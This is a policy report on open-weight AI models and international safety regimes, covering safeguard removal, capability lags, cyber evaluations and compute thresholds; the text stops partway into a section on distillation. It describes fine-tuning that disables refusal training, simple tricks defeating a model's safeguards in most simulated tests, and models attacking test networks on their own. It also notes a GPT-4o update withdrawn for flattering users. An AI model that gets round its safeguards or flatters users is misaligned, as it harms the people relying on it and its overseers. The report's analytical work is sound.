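# Can an International AI Safety Regime Survive the Spread of Open-Weight Models?

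## What is an open-weight model, and what would an international AI safety regime have to do?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned during training, are available for anyone to download. An international AI safety regime is a set of rules on dangerous AI that states agree to, together with the means of checking compliance and enforcing the rules. Most proposals for such a regime focus on a few companies that keep the strongest models on their own computers and sell access to them. These proposals do not fit open-weight models, because the developer hands over the model itself. The best open models are also less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

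### Weights, running and fine-tuning

A language model is a large mathematical function. It turns text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Training sets the weights. A computer compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of data.

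A finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, though leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). At one byte per weight, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

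To run a model, a user loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips, which do the multiplications for each request. The user can do this without contacting the developer, but needs the hardware, and the largest models require a lot of it.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the weights and so changes how the model behaves. It usually costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. Users fine-tune open-weight models to handle minority languages, draft legal documents or take medical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusal. The weights store the effects of that training, so further training on examples of compliance can undo it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there are already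 thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to AI models. In the first four, the developer keeps the weights. It may keep the model entirely to itself, offer it only through an application such as a chatbot, let other companies' software send it requests through a programming interface (an API), or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers. At the fifth level the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. At the sixth and seventh levels the developer also releases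 the training data and code, with restrictions on use at the sixth and none at the seventh.

Only the last of these is open source in the programmer's sense. People often call any downloadable model "open source", which misleads in two ways. Open-source software comes with a licence that permits nearly any use, while many open-weight models carry restrictions. And programmers can read open-source code to learn what a program will do, but nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its weights with similar confidence. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, stressed this second difference. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, put it more bluntly to the institute: "That's not an open model. That's open distribution."

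The missing data and code matter a great deal for science, since outsiders need them to reproduce a model or trace a bias to its source. They matter much less for a safety regime, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. The important distinction for a regime is therefore between models that people can download and models that they cannot. Licence terms do little to restrict how people use a model once they can download it. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

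### What a developer gives up on publication

Every request to a closed model passes through the servers of the developer or of a cloud company working with it. This gives the developer four powers. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses all four over anyone who runs a downloaded copy.

A developer that hosts its own model can log requests, notice that one account has spent a week asking about the same pathogen, and run separate filters on both questions and answers. Once a model is downloaded, the developer receives no data from it and cannot tell who is running it or for what. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer cannot trace a particular misuse to its source afterwards. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights, so the framework is not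 an argument against openness. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but anyone who holds the model can switch them off.

The provider of a closed model can also shut a user's account or refuse service to a whole country, but people running open weights at home don't need an account.

When someone finds a prompt that gets past a closed model's refusals, the developer can fix the fault for every customer at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people switch to it. Hospitals and banks probably will, but a criminal who finds the old version more useful has good reason to keep it.

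Finally, a developer can withdraw a closed model or go back to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model flatter users excessively.

Many publishers of open-weight models also sell access to a version they host, and they keep all four powers over those customers. The benefit is limited, because people with something to hide can download the model instead.

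These are losses of potential control, which a closed developer may not use. Bateman and colleagues argued in 2024 that a closed model provides little of the safety expected from closure if its developer barely monitors it and nobody enforces its terms. Closed weights can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft up to December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen model would be as hard to control as a published one.

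Most of the benefits of publishing a model's weights come from the same features that make the model hard to control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models, taken from Sayash Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, greater scope for customisation, the ability to run the model locally, the developer's inability to rescind access, and its inability to monitor use. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own premises needs the same privacy that hinders monitoring. Researchers who study a model's internals need the weights themselves, and security teams can adapt an open model to look for flaws in their own systems without depending on a foreign supplier who might cut them off.

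### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. Within hours of a release, copies may be on hosting platforms, company servers and private disks in many countries. Hugging Face, the main repository for such models, and the code-hosting site GitHub can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or re-uploaded. A court could order companies in its jurisdiction to delete their copies, but there is no register of who holds the rest.

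Altered versions spread in the same way. Removing the safeguards from a large model takes skill and computing power, but only one person has to do it, because they can then publish the result for everyone else.

So any decision about a set of weights has to come before publication, when people know least about what the model can do. Özcan and colleagues warn that the world may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has released and misused it. Tse and colleagues conclude that, because a publisher cannot rely on monitoring or a later fix, open-weight models should trigger extra precautions at lower test results than closed ones.

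The strength of this argument against openness depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of publishing models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk. Bateman and colleagues found no compelling evidence that any major company had published a model that it clearly should not have, although they were judging the models of mid-2024, which were far weaker than today's. They proposed judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. That standard is sensible for a single release, but Bengio and colleagues point out that each new model may add only a little risk to the one before, and these small steps can add up to a large increase that was not considered in any single decision.

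### Three aims for a regime

An international AI safety regime needs rules and a way to check that they are followed. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. These proposals cover rules and checking but leave open what would happen to a state that refused to take part, which may be the harder problem for open-weight models.

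As of December 2026, no binding global regime for AI safety exists. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is legally binding and had 21 signatories by June (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended its first round in September with a summary note, and its second round, in May 2027, is to seek "common understandings" (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026).

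People who call for a regime want different things from it, and open weights threaten some of those things much more than others.

One aim is to slow development at the frontier, the highest capability that any released model has reached, so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on. A regime with this aim has to govern training, even if every developer keeps its weights private. Open weights make a slowdown harder because they give lagging developers a strong model to build on, and the leaders' lead shrinks if they pause while others do not. The danger that usually motivates a slowdown is humans losing control of AI systems, and how much open weights add to it is in dispute. Tse and colleagues leave that danger out of their framework because they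 see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, though they promise to revisit the question if evidence appears.

Another aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. The usual worries are help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks on essential services. Open weights undermine this aim because a single developer can make a capability widely available by publishing a model that has it, even if twenty others hold theirs back. The largest models still need costly hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. A lone amateur gains less from these models than an organised gang does, at least until smaller models can do the same things.

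The remaining aim is to limit harm once capabilities have spread. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software companies can repair flaws before attackers find them. Measures like these work whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or none, but they are largely untried against AI, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well they work.

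These aims can conflict. Defenders benefit from strong models that they can run and adapt themselves, so a rule that withholds weights to keep them from criminals may also keep them from some defenders. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on whether attackers or defenders would make better use of a given capability, and for how long.

### The levers, and how to test them

Five levers recur in proposals for a regime:

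- A compute threshold attaches legal duties to any model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.
- Licensing forbids a developer to train, release or export a model without a government's permission.
- An evaluation mandate obliges a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities.
- Incident reporting obliges whoever learns of a serious failure or misuse to tell a designated authority.
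- Export controls forbid the transfer of listed items, such as advanced chips or model weights, to certain countries or buyers without a licence.

The same four questions apply to each lever: whom it binds (the developer, the chip maker, the company that hosts the model, or the user), when it acts (before training, before release, or afterwards), how many states must join for it to work, and what still works after people have copied the weights.

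A case from 2026 shows why the last question should be asked separately. The US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic, an American developer, take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. The order bound one company, acted after release and needed no other state's consent, so in those respects it was about as easy to enforce as a rule can be. It worked because Anthropic had never published the weights. If Anthropic had published them a week earlier, the same order would have shut down the company's own service but left every downloaded copy running.

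## How far behind the best closed models are open ones, and who can run them?

Requiring a closed model's weights to stay private, or taking the model offline as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5, keeps its abilities out of general reach only until an open-weight model matches them. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 of the lag between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it range from two to ten months. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers tested and how they decided that an open model had caught up.

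### General ability

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average. In May 2026 it repeated the analysis for the first five months of that year and found a gap of four months.

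The May estimate of four months is an average of daily lags. For each day in the period, the researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model had not been clearly better. The time between the two dates was that day's lag. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted the open model as level if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, since a model that is probably worse can still pass. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would raise the lag to six months.

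Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, and the leading closed-model companies do not always release their strongest models, so the index cannot include them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and measured each open model's lag on the day its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Release-day figures therefore measure the lag at a low point, while Epoch AI's average also includes the days between releases. Raschka's release-day figures still vary widely, from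 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 95 for Kimi K3 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The measured gap also depends on the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Raschka avoided that index for long-run comparisons because its tests change between versions.

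### Skill at cyberattacks

General scores are a poor guide to the abilities that a safety regime is meant to contain. Researchers have measured the lag most carefully for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025.

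The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. They range from tasks a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older.

The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from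 the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag.

On the cyber version of Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was Z.AI's GLM-5.3, with a score of 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That placed it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months. They caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

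Epoch AI's result largely agrees with AISI's. It looks worse for open models because Epoch AI counted back from October, although GLM-5.3 came out in August. At release, GLM-5.3 was about four or five months behind, which is within AISI's range.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Subject | How the lag was counted | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average over time | 3 months |
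| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average over five months, generous rule | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The same, strict rule | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from release of weights | 64 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | Between release dates | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | Back from October | 6–7 months |

The lag also differs greatly between public and private tests. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months on private ones. The likely reason is that developers of open models train on material that resembles the public questions, or tune their models until the public scores rise. The longer figure may be closer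 to what users experience, because real work, like a private test, involves questions that developers haven't seen in advance.

The private figure may be too high, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faults can make a model perform slightly worse. Some private tests were also less private for closed developers than for open ones.

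The estimates also differ on the trend. AISI found that the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the general lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, too small a change to show which trend is right. Both could be real, because the lag varies by skill. Open models trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings. None of these estimates measures help with biological weapons, the other main worry about misuse, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to anything else.

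### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong model, through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model that month and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

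One part of the test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Given a flaw, the model must turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model. None of Kimi K3's attacks achieved the most serious result, which is making the target run any program the attacker chooses. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

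The other part was "The Last Ones", an attack with 32 steps. With a limit of 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Two months earlier, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

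One success in ten matters more for a program than for a person, because a program can try again at once. If the true rate is one in ten, ten further attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and failed attempts set off no alarms. Its designers had also deliberately included a way in. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

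Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally run around the American models, to compare raw ability. A criminal cannot switch them off on a closed model, so Kimi K3 was closer to the American models in usefulness to a criminal than these scores suggest.

The way Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 allowed only some of the usual tests, and the estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

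Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but it was weak at building attacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests the cause may be distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a developer who trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. Even if this guess is right, GLM-5.3 showed a month later that the obstacle did not last long.

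### Checking a forecast

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Based on AISI's lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. Checking this forecast is a way to test whether such lags are useful for prediction.

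GLM-5.3 arrived in August. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that it too was strong at building complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and so has an interest in the comparison, but others also rated the model highly. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, and on Epoch AI's cyber index it scored slightly below the older Mythos Preview, 160 against 165.

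Kimi K3.1 Pro probably closed the rest of the gap. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, though neither could complete AISI's hardest range. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. So an open model had reached the level of Mythos Preview by 4 November, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced and just inside the forecast. Measured from the release of Mythos 5, the lag was about five months.

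AISI warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Open models largely did, but the warning still applies to the next jump. The average lag includes only capabilities that open models have already matched, so an ability they never matched would not lengthen it. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3, and past lags cannot predict when an open model will reach that score.

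A forecast of how long open models will take to catch up also depends on the start date. Companies have stronger models in their laboratories than the ones they sell, so defenders who wait for a public release have already lost some of their time to prepare. The end date depends on when another company catches up and whether it then publishes its weights. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after it began selling access.

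### The hardware a large model needs

To run at a useful speed, Kimi K3 has to fit entirely in the memory of the chips that run it. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, the model's 2.8 trillion weights fill 20 of these chips. Companies usually buy them in servers of eight, so the model needs three servers. Storing each weight in half a byte makes the model slightly less accurate but cuts the requirement to ten chips, or two servers. These are minimum figures, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. The weights could be kept in a machine's ordinary memory, but the model would then answer very slowly.

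A university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that, but almost no individuals could. The newest models are not getting smaller. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

The cost of hardware is a serious obstacle to owning a large model, but few users need to own the chips, because other companies load open weights onto their own servers and charge low prices for each request. Epoch AI lists results for Chinese models that it ran through the American hosts Fireworks and Together. At the developers' advertised rates, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed worse. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry,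 2026) found in a controlled experiment that GLM-5.3 could carry out a sophisticated attack on a web browser with about $1,000 of computing.

A host that runs a model for its customers can monitor them and refuse service, as a closed developer can. The host sees much less if a customer rents bare chips and loads the weights onto them. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. China publishes the strongest open models, but most of the chips that could run them are in the United States.

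People can run smaller models on their own computers, without a hosting company. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from April 2026, has 31 billion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Models of this size are far weaker than Kimi K3, but they improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

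This finding makes Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework less reassuring, since the framework expects the risk from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. If the pattern holds, hardware costs keep a given ability from ordinary individuals for only about a year. The finding is more than a year old and covers general benchmarks, so it may not apply to long cyberattacks. These can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would take far longer on a home computer than on a rented server.

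### Who publishes the models, and who uses them

The strongest open-weight models come from several competing Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, though Epoch AI's records show that Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. American companies including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI also publish weights, as does Mistral in France. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates published a 40-billion-weight model in 2023.

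By Raschka's measure, American open models are about three months behind Chinese ones. On 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, matched the score a closed model had reached 177 days earlier, compared with a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

That figure gives a rough idea of what a regime would gain from China's participation. If every Chinese company stopped publishing weights and American companies continued, the lag would grow from about three months to about six. If the American companies stopped instead, it would not change. To lengthen it much further, a regime would have to bind companies in both countries, and then Mistral and whoever came next. The estimate assumes that American companies would do as well without Chinese models to learn from. It also uses a general index, so the effect on the lag in cyber skills might be different.

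Use of open models does not closely follow their strength. CAISI found that a month after Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes adoption as heavily concentrated in a few models. Lambert notes that many people still pay for the best closed model, and that open models have the cost advantage once they can do a given task. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects them to spread mainly in repetitive automated work, such as routine business processes.

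Download counts are a poor guide to where open models end up, because they do not show how many people use each copy and they miss copies that users pass on. They matter for judging the economic benefits of open weights, and they would help a regulator decide which hosts to approach first. But they are almost useless for assessing misuse, because a criminal group needs only one copy, and an unpopular model works as well as a popular one.

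## Do limits on training compute still catch the models that matter?

A rule meant to keep a capability from criminal groups has to act before anyone publishes the weights, and the training run is the earliest event a government can measure. Several governments therefore use compute thresholds, which impose duties on training runs above a set number of operations (FLOP). These thresholds still give governments early notice of the largest runs, but they catch fewer of the models that matter than they once did, because developers can reach a given capability with less and less compute or start from a model someone else has trained.

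### Why regulators count compute

Before a model exists to be tested, its developer knows roughly how much compute the training will take, because a large run means reserving chips in advance. EU law relies on this. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of foreseeing that a model will cross the EU's compute threshold, which may be before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how states could pause AI development, adds that compute leaves less to argue about than a direct judgement of risk, because it is a quantity.

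Large amounts of compute also take many chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025; full copy hosted by the news site PPC Land, 2025) give developers a simple way to count compute, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the Commission's examples. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while 16 would take 40 years.

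Few organisations own 10,000 such chips, and the largest clusters use too much power to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a threshold places a light burden on the industry because only a few companies can train frontier models, and each does so once or twice a year.

Training compute is a weak measure because it tracks the effort put into a model rather than the danger it poses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold sharply divides developers into those with duties and those without. A model just under the threshold is no safer than one just over it. This is a problem mainly because the relationship between compute and capability isn't fixed.

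### The thresholds in force

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties of testing and risk reduction. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, the EU amended the law in May 2026 and began enforcing most of it on 2 August. The amendment seems to have left the threshold unchanged, since *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper from September, still gives 10²⁵.

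The threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest by arguing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

The rule covers developers anywhere in the world who put a model on the EU market, including by uploading weights for people in the EU to download. A developer can avoid the rule by clearly excluding the EU from distribution. The duties then pass to any company that builds the model into a product for the EU market.

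California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models above that amount, with penalties of up to $1 million (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). A federal order used the same threshold from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025. There is no federal threshold today, though one is being debated in Washington. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which he put at about a hundredth of what leading models use, would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

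Proposals for international agreements vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which include a numerical threshold. The strictest, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and two others would ban it above 10²⁷. The table compares these thresholds with the training compute Rahman lists for various models. DeepSeek and Meta reported their own figures, while Epoch AI estimated those for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

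| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or model |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 (open weights) |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B (open weights) |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | GPT-5 |
| 10²⁶ | California threshold |
| About 10²⁷ | Leading models in late 2026, according to Sacks; ban in two proposals |

GPT-5 alone would not have brought OpenAI under California's law. DeepSeek-V3 is a more awkward case for a safety regime. Its training used about a third of the compute that would meet the EU's threshold, but DeepSeek built R1 on it. R1's release in January 2025 brought the lag of open models behind closed ones to its shortest. The extra training for R1 would have had to use about twice as much compute as V3 for the two together to reach the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used more than eleven times as much compute as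 V3 and was well over the threshold.

The Commission could have designated R1 based on its capabilities, but only after seeing them, and by then the weights were public. This power works much better against a closed developer.

### Estimating a training run

For a language model, the Commission suggests a formula that needs no information about chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

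Active weights are those the model uses to process a given token. Many large models send each token through only a small part of the network, so their total number of weights overstates the computation needed. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active weight for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

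Training a hypothetical model with 10¹¹ (100 billion) active weights on 2 × 10¹³ (20 trillion) tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer would have to notify the Commission. If better methods a year later produced an equally capable model with a third of the compute, the total would fall to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second developer would not have to notify the Commission, although the two models would be equally dangerous.

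Even the first result is less certain than it looks, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. For this model, that means a range of 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵. The result also depends on the developer's honesty. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the other governments it examined had any independent technical means of checking developers' reported figures.

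### How efficiency spreads a capability

A threefold gain in a year is at the low end of the published estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strong limits on AI development, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the slowest rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP drops below the EU's threshold in about two years, and at the fastest in less than seven months. The range is too wide for anyone to predict how long a given threshold will last.

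Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a developer can train a better model for the same money every year. A dollar buys more operations as hardware improves, and better algorithms produce a better model from the same number of operations. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

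The improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets developers get more performance from a given budget, so the leading developers move further ahead (the performance effect).

A hypothetical example shows how the two combine. Suppose three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million on a training run, and a dangerous capability costs $300 million today. Only the richest can afford it. If efficiency triples every year, the middle developer can afford it after one year, when the price falls to $100 million, and the poorest after a little more than three years, when it falls to $10 million. But by the end of the first year, the richest developer's $1 billion buys training that would have cost $3 billion at the start, so that developer will be the first to encounter any new danger that appears at that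 level.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising the largest spenders can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. This supports using thresholds to learn about new capabilities early, but it gives little reason to rely on them to contain old ones, because developers who reach a capability later do so with training runs too small to meet the threshold. They also expect the leaders' advantage to shrink on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which computers have done almost perfectly for two decades. Some harmful uses may have a similar ceiling, since an attacker whose model is good enough to break into a poorly defended network gains little from a better one.

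In the example, the poorest developer would have to wait three years for the price to fall, but it could have the capability at once if either of the others published its model's weights. Pilz and colleagues treat publication as a way around the investment barrier.

These two effects also explain why the EU cannot settle on a threshold. The leaders keep spending more, so more models cross 10²⁵. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon do so and that the Commission had not committed to an update. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, since dangerous capabilities now need less compute.

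Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. The EU defines the capabilities that concern it relative to the most advanced models of the day, so raising its threshold makes sense. A threshold meant to contain a particular ability, such as breaking into company networks, would have to fall every year until it covered universities and small firms. Barnett thinks compute limits would fail if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before that point, a falling threshold would probably create more paperwork and prevent more research than most governments would accept.

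### Distillation

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Those answers include worked solutions that would otherwise have taken a lot of compute to find by trial and error.

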